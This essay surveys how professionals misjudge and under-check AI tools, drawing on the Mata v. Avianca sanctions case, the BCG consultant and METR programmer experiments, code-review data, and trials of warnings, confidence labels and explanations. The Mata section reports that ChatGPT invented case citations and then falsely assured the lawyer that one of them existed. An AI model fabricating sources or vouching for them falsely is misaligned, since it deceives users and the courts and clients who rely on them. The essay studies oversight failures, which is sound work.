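A useful tool may still weaken the skill people need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of those they did without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

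### Mata v. Avianca

Hospital records often can't establish who was right about a scan, but a court can usually check whether a cited case exists. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, describes how two lawyers came to cite cases invented by ChatGPT.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. So he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".

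Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. It produced case names, citations and excerpts. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases. He had known Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his work was reliable.

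Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for one of them himself, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and hadn't found it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up." When the court demanded copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and got the answer that the case "does indeed exist".

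The court imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge named as author of a fake opinion, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023).

Schwartz's account of his own beliefs may be unreliable, since he was trying to avoid punishment. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and rejected Schwartz's claim that even after the court had failed to find several cases, he still couldn't imagine ChatGPT had invented them. But his initial mistake is easy to understand. When a search engine lists a case that you can't open, the problem is most likely your access, whereas a program that generates text may have made up a case that you can't find.

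Suppose he had thought that one in ten of the citations might be invented, and that he would fail to find a real case 20% of the time. Failing to find *Varghese* should then have raised his estimate that it was fake to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

If he thought ChatGPT could not invent cases, no failed search could have changed his mind. He had also confirmed that two of the cases it gave him were real, which may have reassured him about the others.

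More subject expertise might have helped too. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", and the person bringing the claim changes partway through. But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief. He was also working outside his field with a tool he didn't understand, and his own lawyers said he was completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question.

### Why lawyers didn't check

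Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

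Some lawyers made these mistakes because they didn't know that AI can invent cases. One told a court he hadn't checked his quotations because he didn't know this, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who once worked for Donald Trump, took three fake cases from Google's chatbot Bard, which he thought was a "super-charged search engine". He passed them to his own lawyer, who put them in a court filing, and there was confusion over who was supposed to check them.

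*Mata* made this kind of failure famous, but the number of cases kept growing for years afterwards. In October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. More lawyers were presumably using AI, so the growth doesn't show that each was less careful. It does suggest that publicity about invented cases wasn't enough to make every lawyer check for them.

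Lawyers' training may have prepared them for mistakes other than fabricated cases. They learn to check whether a case supports their argument, and they have long used services that flag cases later overturned. Traditional databases gave them little reason to check whether a case existed.

Familiar brands may have made that question seem even less necessary. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that AI research tools sold to lawyers, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries when researchers tested them. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who had relied on an AI tool from Westlaw, a long-established legal research service, without checking its output. A lawyer who has learned to trust Westlaw's database could easily extend that trust to its AI.

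Lack of time probably matters as well. Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and limited support. But small firms make up much of the profession, so one would expect many of the cases to come from them even if they were no more careless than large ones.

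### What the database leaves out

We can't work out from the database how often lawyers misjudge AI tools, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. AI use is common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. The 361 cases would be about one in 280 if American lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in 2026, and about one in 28,000 if they had filed ten million. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is fairly small, all things considered.

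For the same reason, the counts can't show whether legal training helps. Vaquill AI found 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, but a fair comparison requires the number of AI-assisted filings from each group.

The database also leaves out every invented case that a lawyer caught before filing, because deleting a fake citation from a draft leaves no public record. This makes lawyers look worse at checking than they are. Fakes that neither the judge nor the other side noticed are also missing, which makes lawyers look better.

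New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but tests of the models give mixed support for this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in invented citations from one GPT model to the next, and *Commit or Abstain?* notes that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models may do better, but the fall could also be due to lawyers checking more or judges writing less about a familiar problem.

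Even if AI tools invented fewer cases, the briefs they write might not contain fewer mistakes. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that cite real cases but needlessly concede points or leave out strong arguments made in earlier filings. A lawyer can catch a fake citation by looking it up, even in an unfamiliar area of law, but she has to know the client and the case to notice a needless concession.

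## Studies of generative AI at work

Most office work is harder to check than a citation. Someone who writes a report with a language model may never learn whether the report would have been better without it. Researchers can test this by giving a model to some workers but not others. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) did this with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The 2023 experiment used GPT-4, the most capable model then available, and tasks that professionals from the firm designed to resemble the consultants' usual work.

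### The jagged frontier

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing products, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts.

The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the notes changed the right answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions, the data and the notes.

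Participants in each half were randomly assigned to work without AI, with access to GPT-4, or with access to GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
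| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: how well argued, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a *jagged technological frontier*. AI improves people's work on tasks inside the frontier and makes it worse on tasks outside. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people generalised from one AI answer to the next as if a person had given both. Someone who does this will expect a much smoother boundary.

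The consultants had little to warn them that a task was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Language models can do many things nobody designed them to do, and in 2023 their developers gave almost no guidance on where they failed. GPT-4's wrong answers also sounded plausible. Graders who didn't know the right answer to the brand case thought consultants with AI argued better, even when comparing only those who had recommended the wrong brand. A consultant who judged GPT-4's reasoning by how persuasive it was would therefore have felt reassured even when it was wrong.

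The training materials may have made matters worse. Consultants who received them did slightly better on the shoe tasks but were right less often on the brand case, though the drop could be due to chance. They also finished the case fastest, although the firm rewarded quality, not speed.

It's a little too strong to conclude from this that consultants can't tell where the frontier lies. Each consultant worked on only one kind of task, so nobody had to sort tasks into those GPT-4 could do and those it couldn't. The researchers recorded the consultants' answers but not their beliefs, so a consultant might have doubted GPT-4 and followed it anyway. A single case, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed on it, can't show how much of a consultant's real work lies outside the frontier.

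GPT-4 has long been superseded, and a current model might well solve the brand case. The experiment still matters as evidence about people, because consultants working in their own field did worse with a tool they were free to ignore, even though most of their colleagues answered the same question correctly without help.

Firms often hope to learn new tools from junior staff, who tend to try them first. For *Don't expect juniors to teach senior professionals to use generative AI* (2024), Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues interviewed 78 junior consultants who had taken part in the experiment. The consultants suggested ways to ease their managers' worries about the risks of AI, but VentureBeat reports that these suggestions went against what generative AI specialists recommended at the time.

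The Decoder judges the juniors less harshly, noting that they seemed to understand the basic pitfalls. But they mostly proposed changing how people behave instead of changing the system. This is roughly the difference between asking everyone to double-check the AI's figures and having other software recalculate them. Nobody tested either group's advice, so although the interviews show that the juniors disagreed with the specialists, they don't show that following the juniors' advice would have led to more mistakes.

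### Programmers who thought they were faster

Few researchers have asked professionals for a numerical belief about a tool and then checked it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did so at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Between them, the programmers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Each task went like this:

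1. The programmer described a piece of work that the project needed.
2. The programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI.
4. The programmer did the work, submitted it for review, and reported the time it had taken.

Programmers who could use AI were free to choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models of early 2025. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time overall. The researchers measured the true effect as

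(average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how difficult the tasks were. Without the adjustment, the slowdown would have looked even larger, at 34%, because the draw happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks.

| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
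| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The trial is stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged the tools than that the tools slowed them down. The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could be tiny, but the 20% saving the programmers estimated is far outside that range.

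The outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the programmers, although they knew how the trial worked and could earn money for accuracy. The machine-learning experts presumably knew far more than the economists about how language models work, but their average forecast was almost the same. Their general knowledge of AI didn't help them predict how these tools would perform on these projects.

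These beliefs were about speed, not the accuracy of the AI's code. The programmers clearly knew that the code was often wrong. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, three-quarters said they read every line, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. Apparently, they could judge each suggestion and still not realise how much time all the prompting, reading and correcting took.

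They also knew their own work well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would take long. The times they reported afterwards showed nearly the same slowdown as the lengths of their screen recordings. But they couldn't observe how long a task would have taken with AI if they had done it without, or the reverse.

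Comparing their own task times with and without AI wouldn't have helped the programmers much. The average programmer did eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. If task times had a standard deviation of 60% of the average, which seems modest for a mixture of small fixes and new features, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 30% between the two averages. That would make a real slowdown of 19% very hard to notice.

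This may explain why the programmers' beliefs hardly changed during the trial, but it doesn't explain why they were optimistic in the first place. Some said working with AI took less effort, and perhaps easier work feels quicker. The programmers may also have valued easier work for its own sake, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A programmer who keeps using a tool that slows her down isn't necessarily making a mistake, but these programmers also thought they were saving time.

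Expertise may have contributed to the slowdown. AI seemed to slow the programmers more on tasks they already knew how to do, though Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to make such comparisons with confidence. The programmers had years of undocumented knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked, including odd cases the code had to handle. The same tools could well have saved time on a small new project or in an unfamiliar part of an old one.

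### The speed result and the beliefs

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

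METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it can't say how much more.

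METR also thinks the missing tasks are ones where AI saves the most time, so the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates. This assumes programmers can tell which tasks those are. The first trial doesn't rule that out, because someone can overestimate every saving and still rank the tasks correctly. But it is a reason to be somewhat cautious about using programmers' expectations to correct the figures.

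A professional's opinion of a tool can become accurate just because the tool improves. A programmer who said in 2025 that AI saved her 20% of her time was probably wrong. If she says the same in 2026, she may be right without having learned anything about the tool. Testing whether her judgment improved would require comparing her new estimate with a new measurement, and the problems with the second experiment make a trustworthy measurement hard to get.

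People's estimates have since grown. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

AI can speed up a task more than it increases the value of a person's work, because it changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour, when doing so by hand would take a week. If she would never have bothered to build the display by hand, it may make her work only slightly more valuable.

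METR is sceptical of some of the answers. Seven people answered two or more of the questions about value with figures of at least ten times. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that their estimates were more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. To METR's knowledge, only the 2025 trial has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows how far to discount answers like these.

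### Counting output

Researchers can avoid self-reports by counting what programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company counted *pull requests*, or proposed sets of code changes. The average developer made 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

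Some of that growth may not be due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, measured against colleagues' output in the same months, and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own AI use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave increases of less than 20% that could be due to chance, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

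The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, in which programmers worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

Someone also has to check all this code. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number across the company, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and the reported percentages imply roughly the following:

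| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than before but left about nine times as many changes unreviewed. An approval without a comment is hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked at it. The hospital records left a similar doubt about radiologists who accepted the clot detector's findings.

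The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the extra code was sound. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. He and colleagues report no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out a slower decline.

A count of pull requests also can't show whether the code was worth writing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared several stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from the same week a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced this much compared with what they would have done without them:

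| Measure | Output with AI ÷ output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that people's effort and the output of the previous stage are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two matter equally, which is a simplification, a stage's output is

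Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the code coming in and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while people work as before raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Results were similar in four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch didn't increase. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

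This pattern suggests one reason why programmers might overrate their tools. Writing code speeds up the most, and it is also the stage they can watch on screen. Someone who judges AI by how fast code appears could easily believe it has tripled their speed when finished software comes out only slightly faster. This is a guess, because neither Demirer and colleagues nor He and colleagues asked programmers how much they thought AI was helping. Researchers could test it by taking similar measurements and asking the same programmers for their own estimates.

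### Confidence and checking

When reviewers can't read everything, their confidence in the tool seems to affect what they choose to check. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. Those who were more confident in their own skills reported more, including more effort to verify and improve the output, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

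Checking AI output less is sometimes reasonable. A worker may be using her time well if she doesn't study each spelling correction a language model makes, but she may be wrong to trust it equally to add up her expenses. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often the AI was right on each task, so they can't tell when checking less was a mistake. They also can't establish from the survey that confidence caused people to check less. Workers who had checked a tool's output many times and found it good would have become both more confident and less likely to check.

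The link between self-confidence and checking is encouraging for professionals, who usually have good reason to be confident in their own field, but it is based on self-reported effort, which can reveal little. Most of the METR programmers said they read every line of the AI's code, and they were still wrong about whether it saved them time.

Workers' written answers suggested several reasons for not thinking critically, including low motivation and not knowing what the AI was bad at. The second reason is hard to study by survey. A consultant who doesn't know that a model misreads interview notes has no reason to check for that mistake and wouldn't think to report it.

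## Trials of ways to improve experts' judgement of tools

A consultant who doesn't know that a model misreads interview notes could get a warning, a confidence score, practice with the model's mistakes, or a rule against using the model on such notes. A good remedy should lead people to accept fewer of a tool's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones. A warning that made people distrust every output would also lead them to reject right ones.

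Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a remedy works. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. The participants had some experience of buying used cars, but none were dealers. Some saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations.

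| | Verdict only | Assessments and explanations too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The last row is

0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice rejected).

If people agree with this model ten points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. That is almost exactly what happened. The fuller display led people to agree with the model more often, which raised their accuracy because the model was usually right.

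### Warnings and prompts

Some people know how to check a tool but don't, and general warnings seem to help little. Students in Lyell and colleagues' study were told to double-check, but still missed most of the dangers that the alerts failed to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts.

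A more specific warning may do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without a nudge. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers inserted.

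Doctors in the nudge group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Under the plan in the trial's registration, three language models would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

- Red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange if it was above that but below 100%.
- Green if it was 100%.

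The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines the sound and the flawed recommendations, so we can't tell how the nudge affected each. It could have raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points and made no difference on the three sound ones, or raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20 points and lowered them on the sound ones by about 5. Doctors in the team's earlier trial did worse with planted errors despite a 20-hour AI course, so there was plenty of room to improve on the flawed cases.

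The coloured light probably did more than the accuracy figure, which was the same for every case. But the light may work less well outside the trial, because one of the three models in the plan was GPT-5.1 itself. A model may easily detect an error inserted into its answer, since it would not have written that error, but still assign high confidence to its own mistakes.

Other prompts ask people to examine an output before using it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked an AI's plans and drafts for errors. Those who received no such prompt doubted error-free output the most, although the differences could be due to chance. So asking people to check may not make them reject more good work.

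### Displayed confidence

A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the tool is wrong, as with the hedged wording in the laboratory experiments described earlier. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it isn't lower. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

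The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but not on seven others.

| | Label fitted | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias score | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias score | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The automation score is above 1 if people who started out right accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it. The conservatism score is above 1 if people who started out wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. Misleading labels made both problems worse, but they had a far larger effect on the rejection of correct advice.

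The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, but it's weaker evidence that labels help, because every participant had them. The closest comparison is with the five puzzles labelled medium confidence, where the automation score was only 0.07 and the conservatism score was 1.44. Accurate labels may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to accept right answers, though different puzzles carried different labels, and some may have been harder.

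No real tool could have confidence labels that always match whether its answers are right. Even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and the high score makes people more likely to accept those wrong answers.

In a simulated task of steering ships clear of collisions, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. People who were told beforehand which information the aid used followed its advice more and performed better, but the improvement could come from agreeing more often with a mostly reliable aid.

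### Tools that decline to answer

A tool could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which would prevent users from accepting some of its errors. But users might resent this and pay less attention to the rest of its advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this reaction in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. An AI gave some participants advice every time but twice showed others the message "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

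| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Wolczynski and colleagues call the people in the top row experts, but these participants had only rated their own skill, and the study required no credentials. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the silences. Doctors and lawyers tend to be confident in their own fields, so they might react the same way, but nobody has shown that they do.

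Each problem had two good answers, so ignoring the advice wasn't always a mistake. Among confident participants whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes declined. Sometimes declining seems to have kept these participants open to the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice is tiring to evaluate, and the confident participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference.

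The AI randomly declined to give advice, and the advice it did give was always right. The experiment therefore suggests that sometimes declining can make confident people reject good advice less often, but it can't show whether they would also accept bad advice more often. A tool that declined when its advice would be wrong would at least give them less bad advice.

### Practice with the tool's mistakes

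Kahneman and Klein's account of how people acquire skill most directly suggests training by practice. People would use the tool on cases with known answers, including some it gets wrong, and find out immediately when they miss a mistake. Pilots train in a similar way in simulators. There is little evidence on whether this works for experts who use AI.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later made fewer errors of omission but were no better at resisting wrong diagnoses. They had apparently learned to watch for one kind of failure rather than to be wary of the aid in general. The experiment was small, but if the result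 holds, training would have to include each important way a tool fails.

Training would also have to avoid exaggerating how often the tool fails. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes do. A doctor who practises on 20 cases, ten of them with errors, may learn what the errors look like but then reject far too many results from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

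Other kinds of training have had mixed results:

- In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people worked through an AI's explanations to find its weaknesses. Their estimates of its performance became no more accurate, and they relied on it no more appropriately.
- In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), researchers taught people where an AI tends to err. On exam-style questions, people were right about 75% of the time with or without the lesson. The AI was some 20 points better than people working alone, so someone who knew its weak spots may have had no better answer to offer.
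- In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had an AI's help on a cancer-diagnosis task were right 81.3% of the time if they had also practised with it and 75.5% if they had not.

The cancer result is the most encouraging, but practice with the AI also raised the accuracy of people who later worked without it, from 67.8% to 71.0%. About 3 of the 6 points could therefore come from better diagnosis, which leaves at most about 3 for better knowledge of the tool.

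### Explanations

An explanation might let an expert check a tool's reasoning against her own knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

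| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top answer) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct, and only the 12.2-point gain is clearly more than chance. The list did the most harm, as radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five feels complete.

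They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 also made fewer wrong diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, with only four patients misdiagnosed. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared only patients on whom all three outputs were equally right or wrong. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it just as often if the reasoning contained mistakes. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, but there is little sign that they judged it by the reasoning.

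Mishra and colleagues' car buyers responded similarly. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, but explanations did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often. They also followed the model more when they saw that its assessments of a car's photographs and specifications agreed. This agreement did not indicate whether the model was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions, reports that teams with a correct answer switched to an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer. The features of an explanation that teams trusted also differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

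Explanations may be more useful for experts who reject a tool's advice too often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only an AI's answer were wrong on 20.6% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 13.4% for lay people. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly.

### Selective delegation

All these remedies still require someone to judge each output. *Selective delegation* instead uses a rule, made in advance, to send each kind of case to the person, the tool or both. Agarwal and colleagues' policy for dividing up chest X-rays is one such rule, and the Swedish breast-screening trial used a simpler one. Wolczynski and colleagues describe methods that use data to identify when a tool's advice is likely to improve on a person's own judgement. Some of these methods take that person's strengths into account.

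A hospital could set up such a rule like this:

1. Divide past cases by something that staff know before anyone reads them, such as the type of scanner.
2. For each kind of case, measure the errors of the doctor alone, the tool alone and the two together.
3. Send each kind to whichever option does least harm.
4. Keep checking a random sample of every kind, and measure again after each update.

Take the invented X-ray tool that makes most of its errors on portable scanners, and suppose that the doctor alone makes 46 errors in the same 1,000 images:

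| Images | Number | Doctor's errors | Tool's errors | Who reads them | Errors under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 100 | 10 | 40 | Doctor | 10 |
| Other scanners | 900 | 36 | 10 | Tool | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 46 | 50 | | 20 |

The rule more than halves the errors, and the doctor never has to decide whether to believe the tool. The hospital accepts only 10 of the tool's 50 wrong outputs. It also discards 60 correct ones on portable images, but this does little harm because the doctor reads 90 of those 100 images correctly on her own.

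None of this would be possible if the hospital knew only that the tool is right 95% of the time. It needs an error rate for each kind of case, and measuring the rate for a rare kind can take years. It also has to measure how well the doctor and the tool do together, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study sometimes did better without the AI.

The rule can also become dangerous without anyone noticing. Suppose an update raises the tool's errors on the other scanners from 10 to 60. The rule now produces 70 errors, far more than the doctor would make alone, and she sees none of the new ones. The hospital could catch the problem by testing the new version on stored images before using it, or by having her read a random 5% of the images that the tool handles alone. In 45 such images, she could expect about three errors from the new version, while the old one would usually have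 made one or none.

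## What this means for experts who oversee advanced AI

Selective delegation settles in advance which cases a person should read. The European Union's AI Act starts from the person instead. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Overseers must be able to:

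- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output
- stop the system

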